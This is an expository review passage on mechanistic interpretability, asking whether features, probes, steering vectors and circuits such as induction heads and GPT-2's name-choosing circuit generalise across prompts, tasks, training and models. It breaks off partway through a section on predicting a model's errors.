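# Whether interpretability yields general mappings from internal features to model behaviour

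## Features, behaviour and what a general mapping would be

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that studies the computations inside trained neural networks. Developers design a large language model's training process but not the internal mechanisms that training produces, and they mostly do not understand those mechanisms. Interpretability researchers look for internal patterns that accompany something recognisable, such as a topic, a language, a false statement or an upcoming refusal, and then connect those patterns to the model's behaviour. A typical finding is that the model refuses a request when a certain pattern is strong and complies once a researcher removes the pattern.

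A mapping is a rule from internal state to behaviour. It is general if it still holds when the prompts, tasks, training or model change, and local if it holds only near the conditions in which it was found. Researchers hope for general mappings. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding a network as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to achieve some other practical goal. Practical uses also need generality. A deception monitor, for example, has to work on conversations that nobody has read yet, and often on a newer model than the one its makers studied.

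### From tokens to a next-token distribution

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Almost all current language models are transformers, and Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described the transformer in a way that suits the study of its insides. The model looks up each token in a table and retrieves a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. This vector starts the residual stream at that token's position. A stack of layers follows. Each layer reads the stream, computes something and adds the result back in:

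$$x_{\ell+1} = x_\ell + a_\ell + m_\ell$$

Here $x_\ell$ is the stream at one position as layer $\ell$ receives it, $a_\ell$ is what the layer's attention heads add, and $m_\ell$ is what its MLP block adds. The stream at any layer is therefore the sum of the original token vector and everything the earlier layers have added. An activation is the list of numbers at a given layer and position.

Attention heads move information between positions. A head computes how much the current token should draw on each earlier one, reads from the streams at those positions, and writes a transformed version of what it read into the stream at the current position. A model without heads could predict the next token only from the current one, so it could learn that "Obama" often follows "Barack" but could not use a name from two sentences back. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) block works on each position separately.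 It consists of neurons, typically four for every dimension of the stream. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream, passes it through a nonlinear function, and adds a fixed vector, scaled by the result, to the stream.

After the last layer the model multiplies the stream by a final matrix, the unembedding, which yields one score $z_i$ for each token $i$ in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

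$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

A program picks a token from this distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Behaviour in the everyday sense, such as refusing or lying, happens over many of these steps.

The individual numbers in the residual stream have no fixed meaning. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole space, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. This gives researchers a reason to look for directions in the stream instead of single coordinates.

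### Features and the tools for finding them

A feature is a pattern in the activations that researchers take to stand for a property of the input or of the upcoming output. The simplest candidate is a single neuron. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata et al., 2020) reports neurons in the image classifier InceptionV1 that respond to curves in a particular orientation, and another neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. The paper attributes such mixtures to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by letting features share neurons, which does little harm as long as those features seldom occur together. A feature is therefore often a direction in activation space, and its strength is how far an activation lies along that direction.

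A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network trained to separate the features packed into each activation by rewriting the activation as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of features. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) reports that one feature in such a dictionary for Gemma 2-2B, a small open model from Google, was active on 88% of the study's questions about invented places and people and on none about real ones. A circuit is a small set of components, and the connections between them, that researchers hold responsible for a behaviour. In InceptionV1's car circuit, a neuron combines features for windows at the top of its field of view with features for wheels at the bottom.

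The remaining tools test what a pattern correlates with, or what depends on it. A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, that researchers train to read a property from activations. For example, it might use the activation at the end of a sentence to classify the sentence as true or false. Ablation removes or zeroes part of the computation. When Galeone and colleagues zeroed attention in Gemma 2-2B from layer 13 onwards, correct answers to questions about real things fell from 100% to none, whereas starting at layer 17 left 95% of them correct. Activation patching copies an activation from one run into another. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of copying activations from "the capital of Italy is" into a run on "the capital of France is". If the answer changes from Paris to Rome, the copied part carries whatever differs between the two prompts. The test does not show what carries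 the information they share, such as the fact that the answer is a city. A steering vector is a vector that researchers add to the activations to change behaviour. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) describes one that changes the language in which models from several families write.

### Computing, reading and adding a direction

The commonest recipe for a direction is the difference of means, and a toy case with a three-number stream is enough to show it. Suppose that two formally worded prompts give the activations (4, 1, 2) and (6, 1, 0), and two casual ones give (2, −3, 0) and (0, −1, 2). The formal mean is (5, 1, 1) and the casual mean is (1, −2, 1). Subtracting one from the other gives (4, 3, 0), a vector of length 5, and dividing by the length gives the direction

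$$d = \frac{\mu_{\text{formal}} - \mu_{\text{casual}}}{\lVert \mu_{\text{formal}} - \mu_{\text{casual}} \rVert} = (0.8,\ 0.6,\ 0)$$

The feature's value in a new activation is the activation's projection onto $d$, which is the sum of their entry-by-entry products. The formal mean projects to 4.6 and the casual mean to −0.4, so a natural cut-off is the midpoint, 2.1. A new prompt with activation (3, 2, 4) projects to 0.8 × 3 + 0.6 × 2 = 3.6, which is above the cut-off, so it counts as formal.

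Steering adds a multiple of $d$ to the activation. For example, a casual prompt with activation (1, −1, 3) has a projection of 0.2 onto $d$. Adding $5d$ changes the activation to (5, 2, 3), which has a projection of 5.2. Ablating the direction subtracts the activation's projection onto $d$. For the activation (3, 2, 4), this gives (3, 2, 4) − 3.6$d$ = (0.12, −0.16, 4), which has a projection of zero.

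Adding $5d$ raises the reading by 5 as a matter of arithmetic. Whether the model then writes more formally depends on what the later layers do with the altered stream, which only an experiment can determine.

### Predicting, changing and naming

People want a mapping for three different purposes: to predict behaviour from an internal state, to change behaviour by changing the state, or to name what the state represents. Success at one sometimes brings success at the others. For example, when asked for output in JSON, a data format, Gemma 2-2B always wraps it in code markers that users may not want. Galeone and colleagues built a direction from the unembedding entries for the two competing opening symbols. Projection onto this direction separated wrapped from clean output, and adding it removed the markers on every query, while none of 100 random directions had any effect.

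The same researchers then gave the model 50 questions about things that do not exist ("What is the capital of Norlandia?") and 50 about real things. A probe separated the two groups with an AUROC (the chance that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one) of 1.000. The difference-of-means direction also separated them perfectly, but adding it made the model refuse less and fabricate more. A direction built from words that open a refusal, such as "cannot", detected invented entities with an AUROC of only about 0.7. How much better this refusal direction steers is less clear than the paper suggests. In a trial on 20 invented entities, a detection direction built from cautious opening words raised refusals from 60% to 85%. The refusal direction, with its small overlap with the detection direction removed, raised them to 80%, a difference of one question. The finding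 that adding the difference-of-means direction reduced refusals is more solid.

Detecting that an entity was invented did not determine how a model responded, either. Invented and real entities are also separated along the matching directions in Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen-2.5-1.5B, two other small models. But Llama refused every question about an invented entity, Qwen refused 40% of them, and Gemma made up an answer to about 70%.

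In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) found a similar split in a medical task. Physicians had judged 400 patient messages and case descriptions, 144 of which described a hazard. Qwen 2.5 7B flagged 65 of the 144, while a probe on its activations separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.982. The best steering vector corrected 19 of the 79 misses but made the model miss 4 of the 65 hazards it had caught. Steering with SAE features changed no answers, but that result deserves little weight because the SAE was trained on these 400 cases alone and was not very sparse, with about 1,455 features active per token. The paper's headline figure, a gap of 53 percentage points between internal knowledge and output, subtracts the share of hazards flagged from an AUROC, and these are different kinds of quantity. The probe learned the physicians'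 labels, so it predicts whether the patient is in danger, not what the model will answer.

A feature can be read perfectly from a model's activations and still give no control over its behaviour. According to *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026), the effect of a steering vector depends roughly on how the unembedding maps it to output scores. Two groups of prompts can lie far apart along a direction that barely affects those scores.

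The features a probe reads can also overlap only partly with those that control the model's answers. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) broke down the direction of a truth probe for Gemma-2-9B into SAE features, using prompts that told the model to answer falsely. They ranked the features by alignment with the probe and, separately, by how sensitive the model's True/False answer was to them. The top 200 of each ranking had 22 features in common. Ablating shared features flipped between 13% and 27% of the answers, depending on the number removed. Ablating features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and ablating random ones flipped 1%. On statements not used in the ranking, the difference persisted but shrank to 12% against 8.5%.

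Their experiment also bears on how to name the features. In one test, 90 answers flipped, 86 of them from True to False, and the model became no more accurate. "Truth" is a fair name for what the probe reads, but "leaning towards the answer True" would better describe the ablated features' effect on the output.

Even when a vector steers a model well, its meaning may remain uncertain. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) explain why in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*. For small changes, a steering vector $v$ shifts the logits by about $Jv$, where the matrix $J$ records how the logits respond to the activation. If another vector $u$ has $Ju = 0$, then $v$ and $v + u$ produce the same shift, so we cannot identify from behaviour which of them represents formality or honesty. Their test with random additions is weak, because the added vectors had length one,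 which may be tiny compared with the activations. A better test compared vectors extracted by two standard methods, across five traits and two models. The two vectors in each pair pointed in very different directions, with cosines from −0.54 to 0.32 (1 would mean the same direction), but their outputs scored similarly. This is good evidence only if the steering was strong, since two vectors that both have little effect will also look equivalent.

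The name people give a feature can also depend on which examples they see. Sharkey and colleagues describe a 2021 study by Bolukbasi and others in which people labelled directions in the language model BERT by looking at the texts that activated them most. When the texts came from a different dataset, the labellers gave the same direction a very different meaning.

### Dispositions and four kinds of change

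Most people who ask what a model "does" want to know its behavioural dispositions, meaning what it would do across a range of circumstances, including ones not yet observed. A glass is fragile even if nobody has dropped it, and a model with a backdoor is disposed to misbehave when a certain phrase appears even if no tester has ever typed the phrase. Sharkey and colleagues argue that no finite set of behavioural tests can fully capture such dispositions, and they consider this one of the main reasons to study a model's internals.

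A rule that fits only the prompts on which researchers built it adds little to a record of what the model did on those prompts. A mapping to dispositions has to specify what follows from an internal state whenever that state arises, and a full forecast also requires knowing which circumstances produce the state. Claims of absence are the most demanding. The claim that a model contains no mechanism for deliberate harm, for example, covers every possible input, and Sharkey and colleagues think the strong version of that claim needs substantial progress in interpretability methods.

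"Not yet observed" can mean several things, and a mapping may hold under one kind of change but fail under another. The mildest is a change of prompts, where the wording, subject or language differs but the task stays the same. *Representation Without Control* (2026) reports that a signal in Gemma for whether an earlier gain or loss is final or only on paper could still be read on prompts that had not been used to find it. The signal did not reliably control the model's risk choices, so being readable across prompts does not guarantee control over behaviour. The task itself can also change, as when someone builds a lie detector on short factual statements and then applies it to a model acting as a sales agent.

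Further training changes a model's weights, which can reverse how a direction separates inputs even when its angle to another direction barely changes. Galeone and colleagues found that the cosine between their detection and refusal directions was 0.1197 in the original Gemma 2-2B and 0.1200 after instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. In the original model, real entities lay 23.2 units further along the detection direction than invented ones. After tuning, invented entities lay 49.8 units further along it than real ones, so a cut-off set on the original model would have sorted the tuned model's activations backwards.

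The last kind is a change of model, ranging from another random seed to another size to another family. A mapping may carry over only in part. Galeone and colleagues tried steering with the direction for invented entities on three small models. It had some effect in all three, but the strength needed was 15 in Gemma, 5 in Qwen and only 1 in Llama, and the nine-billion-parameter Gemma was hard to steer. *Steering the Language Axis* likewise found that the output language can be controlled across model families, but the best layer for doing so varies.

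### The universality hypothesis and its rival

The most hopeful position on that last kind of change predates the current generation of language models. In 2020 Olah and colleagues made three claims that they called speculative, and the third was universality: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." They had seen curve detectors, and detectors for the boundary between fine and coarse texture, in four image classifiers of different design and in networks trained on pictures of places instead of objects. They called this evidence anecdotal, and they worried that two features can fire on much the same images and still differ, as a detector for fur and a detector for dogs would.

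The case for universality rests on the idea that networks which face the same problem will tend to find the same useful intermediate steps. Much hangs on it. Olah and colleagues imagined, if the hypothesis held in its strongest form, a periodic table of features that researchers could consult for any model. If it were mostly false, researchers would have to concentrate on a few important models "and hope they stop changing every year". They allowed for worlds in between, where some lessons transfer and others do not. (A later and broader proposal, that whole representations converge as models grow, belongs with the evidence on carrying directions between models.)

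On the opposing view, a finding describes only the model, data and method that produced it, and any wider claim needs its own evidence. There are good reasons for this caution. Sharkey and colleagues observe that researchers have picked tasks that are easy to study, and that the features an SAE finds depend on the text used to train it. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, adds that the models available for study are whatever laboratories chose to build and release, so nobody can treat them as a fair sample of possible models. Interpretability could still be useful on this view, because automated tools might map each new model afresh. Trott replies that a theory of which models resemble each other would still be worth having, to make sense of all those maps.

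Trott also asks what it would mean for two models to have "the same" mechanism. The mechanism could do the same job, appear at the same point in training, sit in the same place, connect to the same neighbours, or occupy a similar region of weight space. To test whether models that match in one of these ways also match in others, Trott followed attention heads that attend to the immediately preceding token, in nine seeds each of four small Pythia models, a family whose developers published snapshots from throughout training. The heads emerged after about two billion tokens in every model, but their location varied. In the smallest model, they formed in layer 3 in some seeds and layer 4 in others. This is about the easiest test possible, because the pattern is simple and the models are closely related and trained on the same data. Trott also measured only which tokens the heads attend to, not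 what the models use the heads for. Even so, the results show that whether a rule generalises depends heavily on how it is worded. A rule that identifies a head by its layer and number can fail on the next seed, but a rule that such a head will have formed by a certain point in training held for every model in the set.

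## Circuits for copying text and for choosing a name

The heads that Trott followed across seeds attend to the previous token. They are one half of the induction circuit, the best-known circuit in language models, which continues text that has begun to repeat. A larger circuit, in an older model, identifies which of two people received something. Researchers have described head by head how the model gets from the prompt to the answer in both cases, so these circuits are a fair test of whether such a description holds beyond the prompts and the model it came from.

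### How a model continues repeated text

If a text mentions Zorbin Quill and the name Zorbin comes up again some sentences later, "Quill" is a good guess for the next word, even if the pair never occurred in the training data. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes how two attention heads in different layers produce this guess. The steps below treat each name as one token.

1. At the position of "Quill", a previous-token head attends to "Zorbin" and writes into the residual stream that the preceding token was "Zorbin".
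2. When "Zorbin" appears again, an induction head in a later layer compares this token with what the stream holds at earlier positions. The best match is the position of "Quill", because the stream there now records "Zorbin" as its predecessor.
3. The induction head attends to "Quill" and copies it, which raises the logit of "Quill" as the next token.

The previous-token head must be in an earlier layer than the induction head, because the induction head can only match against what the previous-token head has already written. The rule is [A][B] … [A] → [B]. It does not depend on particular words, and it works on random tokens as well as on names.

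The 2022 paper also argued that induction heads play a major part in a model's ability to pick up a task from its prompt (in-context learning), including in large models. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found a separate kind of induction head, which copies whole words or concepts instead of single tokens and which models use for tasks such as translating a word. When the researchers ablated the token-level heads, models paraphrased passages that they would otherwise have copied verbatim. The link from token-level induction heads to literal copying is therefore solid, but their link to in-context learning in general is weaker. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the concept-level heads may matter more there.

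### How GPT-2 small chooses a name

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, tried to explain a complete behaviour of GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. The model had to supply the next word after an opening like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. Across 100,000 such sentences, the model scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time, and the right name's logit was higher by 3.56 on average. Most experiments on this task measure that gap, which leaves out the other words the model could predict, and the right name's average probability was only 49%.

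A simple procedure solves the task: list the names in the sentence, drop any name that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. Wang and colleagues argued that the model's heads carry it out in this way:

- At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" and write a signal that this name is a repeat, along with its earlier position. A previous-token head and some induction heads deliver much the same signal by another route, so the induction circuit turns up here as a part of something bigger.
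- At the last word, "to", S-inhibition heads (S for subject) attend to the second "John", pick up the signal and write a vector that turns the next group of heads away from both mentions of John.
- Name-mover heads, also at "to", attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

They found these heads by working backwards from the logits with path patching, a refinement of activation patching. Path patching replaces what a head sends along one route with what it would send in a sentence about three unrelated people, and leaves the other routes unchanged. If the gap between the two names' logits shrinks, the route mattered. They also tested whether the heads do what they were thought to do. When a name-mover head reads a name, that name is among the head's top five output tokens over 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

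The finished circuit has 26 heads in seven classes, some of which complicate the simple account of how it works. Negative name-mover heads push against the right answer, perhaps as a hedge against mistakes. Backup name-mover heads normally do little, but they take over the copying when a researcher knocks out the regular name-mover heads. The circuit also failed the hardest test Wang and colleagues set for it. It contains no MLP blocks because they chose to study only attention, yet the model could not do the task at all when every MLP block after the first layer was knocked out.

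### Other prompts

*CircuitKIT* (2026) calls this the most replicated task in the literature on finding circuits, so there is unusually good evidence on what happens when the prompts change. The three-step procedure makes a sharp prediction: if both names occur twice, dropping the repeats leaves no answer. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested it by inserting "Mary was happy" between the two clauses. GPT-2 small still preferred "Mary" about 89% of the time. (Wang and colleagues had tried similar sentences in order to make the model fail, a use of the circuit that belongs with the prediction of errors.)

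Nainani and colleagues then ran the circuit on 200 prompts of each kind, with everything else in the model knocked out. The table gives the average difference between the logits of the right and wrong names.

| Prompt | Whole model | Original circuit alone | Circuit with added connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary once, John twice | 3.48 | 3.12 | – |
| Mary twice, John twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
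| Mary three times, John twice | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

On the altered prompts, the circuit did better than the full model, which is a bad sign for an explanation of that model. This happened because the routes from Mary's position to the duplicate-token heads carry nothing important in the original prompts, so they are not in the circuit and the knockout test removes them. Only the repeated "John" can then trigger inhibition, so the isolated circuit suppresses the wrong name every time. In the intact model, several of the heads involved attend about equally to the repeated "Mary" and the repeated "John".

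A new search on the altered prompts found the same 26 heads. The only change was that each extra mention of Mary added ten connections to the original 110. With these, the circuit reached about 77% of the model's own score. Nainani and colleagues see this as strong generalisation, and they are right about the list of heads, but the account of what the heads compute generalised less well. The procedure it describes gives no answer when both names repeat, but the model still gives one, and its choice seems to depend partly on a previous-token head that mostly attends to whichever name came first.

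Finer methods reveal more variation. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced a separate circuit for each prompt and found that the circuits fall into clusters. In GPT-2 small the clusters follow the order of the names, and in Pythia-160M they follow smaller changes in wording. The heads receive different signals in different clusters. When Franco and colleagues tested the task in four languages, the same components were involved, but the signals between them were often specific to one language.

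A direct test of whether a circuit transfers is to find it on one version of a task and run it on another. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, did this for 136 pairs of versions drawn from four tasks and three models. The versions differed in ways such as active or passive voice, or two people or three. In 43 pairs each circuit worked on the other version, in 86 only one did, and in 7 neither did. Circuits transferred both ways in all nine pairs of repeated-sequence prompts, the kind that induction heads handle, but in only three of the 21 pairs of name-choosing prompts.

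Rai and colleagues counted any shortfall larger than sampling noise as a failure, so some of these failures may be slight, but others are large. In one task, the prompt lists objects and the boxes they are in, then asks for the object in one box. A Qwen circuit found on questions about the first object in the list recovered 93% of the model's performance on such questions but only 27% on questions about the eighth. A good score also does not prove that a circuit is a single mechanism. In Llama-3.1-8B, a circuit for addition scored −0.17 on the box task (1 matches the full model and 0 is no better than having no circuit), and a circuit for the box task scored 0.12 on addition. A circuit found on an even mix of the two kinds of prompt scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes.

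Two circuits can, however, differ in structure and still use the same mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) had five Pythia models copy sequences of unrelated words and varied only how common the words were. The 75 circuits they extracted differed in structure between frequency bands. But connections found for only one band also helped on the others, and in the four larger models a core common to most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. To check that their method could detect a real difference, they trained small models to follow two different rules, and it detected one. These results do not overturn the failures that Rai and colleagues found, because that study compared what the circuits could do as well as their structure. They do show that structural overlap alone is weak evidence for or against a shared mechanism.

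Replacing the description of a task with examples, such as "Korea: Seoul; Japan:", is a bigger change of prompt. In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for attention heads whose outputs, when translated into vocabulary words through the unembedding, identify the task. One head in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct yields "cities" when the task is to name a capital, whether the prompt uses instructions or examples. Across 17 simple tasks, the two kinds of prompt shared an average of 73% of these heads. The criterion is lenient, since a head needs only one matching word among its top ten on a tenth of the prompts. The patching results are better evidence. Copying average activations from either kind of prompt into a bare prompt such as "Japan:" raised accuracy in similar ways, while activations from a related task did not have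 the same effect.

Yang and colleagues also linked these heads to the model's failures. The heads' output was on average stronger on prompts that the model answered correctly. When they replaced the output on failed prompts with a scaled-up average from successful ones, the model answered some of the failed prompts correctly. This is a step towards a general mapping, because one internal quantity tracks success across differently worded prompts. The mapping is still partial, since the heads accounted for between 10% and 90% of performance, depending on the task.

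### Other seeds, sizes and families

Trott names five ways in which mechanisms in two models can match: functional, developmental, positional, relational and configurational. Trott considers induction heads a promising candidate on the first four. They fit the same definition in models of many sizes, form on a similar schedule, tend to sit at a similar relative depth and work with a previous-token head. The link to a previous-token head follows from how researchers define induction heads, so it is not independent evidence. Trott makes no such claim about the configurational axis, which concerns their place in weight space.

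Trott's own experiment measured previous-token heads by the share of attention they give to the preceding token, averaged over ten English stories and taken at 16 points in training. A single curve over training time accounted for 95% of the variation in the strongest head across all seeds and sizes. The curves correlated at 0.99 on average between seeds of the same size and at 0.95 between models of different sizes. Curves that all start low, climb once and level off can easily correlate this highly, so their common starting time is more informative. Larger models formed the heads slightly earlier, with a steeper rise and a higher peak. The exact layer varied, but later layers generally gave the preceding token less attention.

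The main evidence on how complete circuits change during training comes from Tigges and colleagues (2024), who tracked the name-choosing circuit and others over 300 billion tokens of training in Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. Bayat Makou and colleagues summarise the finding as a stable algorithm carried out by components that fluctuated. A list of the attention heads in a circuit would therefore have gone out of date during training, as it can when a model is retrained from a different seed.

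All these Pythia models share a design and training text, and results from elsewhere are less uniform. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) lists several kinds of head that researchers have found in more than one model. It also includes a case in which two models with different initial weights developed qualitatively different circuits for modular addition (addition that wraps around, as hours do on a clock).

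*Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, from 2026, extends the comparison to models from different developers with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters. Qwen models of different sizes compared two numbers in much the same way, with a few attention heads writing the relevant signal. In the other model families, the information appeared much earlier and many components contributed to it. Models can therefore do even a simple task equally well by different means.

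### Whether a circuit belongs to its task

Most of these experiments test whether a circuit still works when something changes. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) instead asked what the results would look like if a circuit had little specific connection to its task. They studied six tasks (addition, true/false logic, choosing a name, a multiple-choice question about an object's colour, and an easy and a hard set of science questions) in five models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families.

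For each of 1,000 examples per task, they scored every attention head and MLP block by its estimated effect on the answer and took the top 10% as that example's circuit. The task's circuit was every component that appeared in at least half of the example circuits. They repeated this with single MLP neurons in place of heads and blocks. Patching every component separately would take too long, so they estimated the effects of patching with two faster methods, EAP-IG and RelP, which use gradients or similar signals passed back through the model.

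Their measure of consistency is reuse, the average share of an example's circuit $C_i$ that also belongs to the task's circuit $S$. To compare the circuits of two tasks they used the Jaccard index, the number of components in both circuits divided by the number in either:

$$\text{Reuse} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|S \cap C_i|}{|C_i|} \qquad\qquad J(S_A, S_B) = \frac{|S_A \cap S_B|}{|S_A \cup S_B|}$$

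Suppose three examples of a task give the circuits {a, b, c, d}, {a, b, c, e} and {a, b, f, g}. Only a, b and c appear in at least half of them, so the task's circuit is {a, b, c}. It covers 3/4, 3/4 and 2/4 of the example circuits, and reuse is the average, 67%. If another task has the circuit {a, b, h}, the two tasks' circuits share two of four distinct components, which gives a Jaccard index of 0.5. In Gemma 2 2B, the circuits for addition and another task shared 20 components on average, with 4 found only for addition and 3 only for the other task, which gives 20/27, or 0.74. The same calculation for Llama-3.2-3B gives 26/89, or 0.29.

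Reuse does not show whether the components matter, so Li and Subramani zeroed each task's circuit and measured accuracy on 200 fresh examples. Zeroing any tenth of a model does damage, so as a control they also zeroed a random set of the same number of heads and blocks from outside the circuit. They defined necessity as the extra accuracy lost by zeroing the circuit instead of the control, as a share of the model's normal accuracy. To test whether the damage was specific to the task, they computed a specificity gap, which is the accuracy a task loses when its own circuit is zeroed minus the average it loses when one of the other five circuits is zeroed.

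| Units and method | Reuse (median) | Necessity (mean) | Specificity gap (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.56 | 0.7 points |
| Heads and MLP blocks, RelP | 78.4% | 0.11 | 5.4 points |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 3.9% | 0.49 | 29.4 points |
| Neurons, RelP | 4.5% | 0.50 | 26.8 points |

Circuits made of whole heads and blocks are consistent across examples, but removing the addition circuit hurts addition barely more than removing the circuit for science questions does. Circuits made of neurons are much more specific to their tasks, but very few neurons recur across examples of the same task. Li and Subramani found the same contrast when they replaced activations with their averages instead of with zero.

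The choice of method mattered more than the choice of task. Circuits that EAP-IG and RelP found for the same task had a Jaccard index of 0.23, while circuits that a single method found for two different tasks averaged 0.56 with EAP-IG and about 0.38 with RelP. Some of this disagreement may be harmless, since Bayat Makou and colleagues found circuits that looked very different but were interchangeable. Even so, a published "circuit for addition" that was found with only one method depends heavily on that method.

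The 0.7-point gap should be discounted somewhat because the EAP-IG circuits contain so many MLP blocks. In Gemma 2 2B, the circuit for addition consists of 24 of the model's 26 MLP blocks and no attention heads. In Llama-3.2-3B, it contains all 28 MLP blocks. A model that has lost most of its MLP blocks will fail at nearly every task, so removing these circuits can hardly show differences between tasks. Too few blocks also remain outside the circuits to build a control with the same mix of MLP blocks and attention heads. RelP picks fewer MLP blocks, and its gap was about 13 points in the two Gemma models. But the gap was close to zero in the Llama and Qwen models, and RelP's circuits were barely more necessary than random sets. The finding that these circuits are not task-specific still holds, but it is a weak measurement of how little attention heads specialise.

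### A mechanism or a general-purpose core

Researchers had earlier found overlap between circuits encouraging. Merullo and colleagues (2024) found that 78% of the heads in GPT-2 medium's name-choosing circuit also serve a task about the colours of objects, which suggested a common algorithm. Li and Subramani point out that a shared component might equally be one that every task needs, and their further tests mostly favour this reading. They split pairs of circuits into components that both tasks use and components that only one uses, this time counting only those that appeared in every example. Removing the shared components did the most damage on every task except addition. The components found only for name-choosing were hardly necessary even for that task, perhaps because backup heads compensated. Removing the components found only for addition reduced accuracy by 95% on addition and by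 25% on the other tasks.

In Llama-3.2-3B, all six tasks used the same 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads. One of the heads mostly attends to the marker at the start of the text, which heads often do when they are contributing little. Another gives much of its attention to the parts of the input that matter to the problem: digits in addition, truth values in logic, and names in name-choosing. This is useful, but the head does it in every task, so knowing that it is active would not tell anyone which task the model is doing.

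Behaviours that share components might be distinguished by the signals those components carry. The head in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that yields "cities" for questions about capitals yields "companies" when the question is who makes a product. Franco and colleagues likewise found different signals running through the same components in different languages. However, signals vary more than components do. Li and Subramani tried SAE features in place of components in Gemma 2 2B and got circuits about as specific as those made of neurons, but only slightly more consistent. Removing the 256 features that recurred across name-choosing prompts left accuracy at 100%, while removing each prompt's own top features cut the probability of the right name by a factor of more than 100,000. They conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template and that the features that select the name differ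 from prompt to prompt. This is plausible but uncertain, because each prompt's own set was several times larger than 256.

The claim that a circuit explains a behaviour can be true in the sense that the behaviour depends on the circuit's components, yet we may learn little from it about what distinguishes that behaviour from others. Wang and colleagues' account is better supported than an automatically extracted list of components because they tested what each class of heads reads and writes. Nainani and colleagues showed that this part of the account is incomplete.

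The induction rule held in every prompt variation tested here, while the name-choosing circuit kept its heads on other prompts but needed new connections and sometimes different signals. The components carried over to other tasks so freely that little could be learned from them about any one task. In Pythia, the name-choosing algorithm survived further training but moved between heads. In OLMo-2-1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, the necessity of the name-choosing circuit that Li and Subramani extracted fell from at least 50% to about 10% after a final training phase on curated text. Induction heads reappear widely in other models and on a similar schedule, whereas the number-comparison circuit was consistent only within the Qwen family.

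## Predicting a model's errors from a known mechanism

If researchers know how a model solves a task, they should be able to predict where it will fail. Wang and colleagues used their name-choosing circuit to mislead GPT-2 small by repeating the right name. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) predicted errors more systematically in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. They located the steps by which a model solves a task on familiar prompts, then used those steps to predict which of its answers to altered prompts were wrong.

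### Locating the steps of a task

The procedure starts from a high-level causal model, which is a short algorithm that the language model may be running. In one task, PriceTag, the language model must determine whether an item's price lies within a range, for example whether \$7 is between \$5 and \$9. The algorithm for this task checks whether the price is above the lower bound and whether it is below the upper bound, and answers yes only if both are true. Huang and colleagues took their algorithms from earlier interpretability research.

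The next step is to find where the language model stores the result of each check. Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for a subspace of the residual stream, at a given layer and token, that holds one variable of the algorithm. It relies on interchange interventions, a form of activation patching that copies only part of an activation. Researchers run the model on a base prompt and a source prompt, then give the base activation the source's content within the subspace:

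$$r_{\text{new}} = (I - U^\top U)\, r_{\text{base}} + U^\top U\, r_{\text{source}}$$

The rows of $U$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace. $U^\top U\,r$ is the part of an activation $r$ inside the subspace, and $(I - U^\top U)\,r$ is the rest. If the subspace is a single direction, the intervention replaces the base's projection onto that direction with the source's.

Suppose the question in the base prompt is whether a \$3 item costs between \$5 and \$9. The lower-bound check is false, so the model answers no. In the source prompt the item costs \$7, so the check is true. If the subspace holds this check, copying its content from source to base should change the answer to yes, because the upper-bound check was already true. DAS adjusts $U$ to maximize the interchange intervention accuracy, which is the share of swaps that give the answer the algorithm predicts. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct,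 the most useful subspaces for prediction were in layers 8 to 10 for the lower bound and layers 11 and 12 for the upper bound, at the whole-number part of the item's price.

### Counterfactual simulation and value probing

Huang and colleagues then replaced the dollar signs with lira signs. This makes no difference to the comparison of numbers, but the model's accuracy fell from 96% to 91%. Their first predictor, counterfactual simulation, judges an answer to a lira prompt by copying the state behind it into dollar prompts that the model answers correctly. For a yes to the question whether an item at 7 lira costs between 5 and 9 lira, it would work like this:

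1. A yes implies that both checks came out true.
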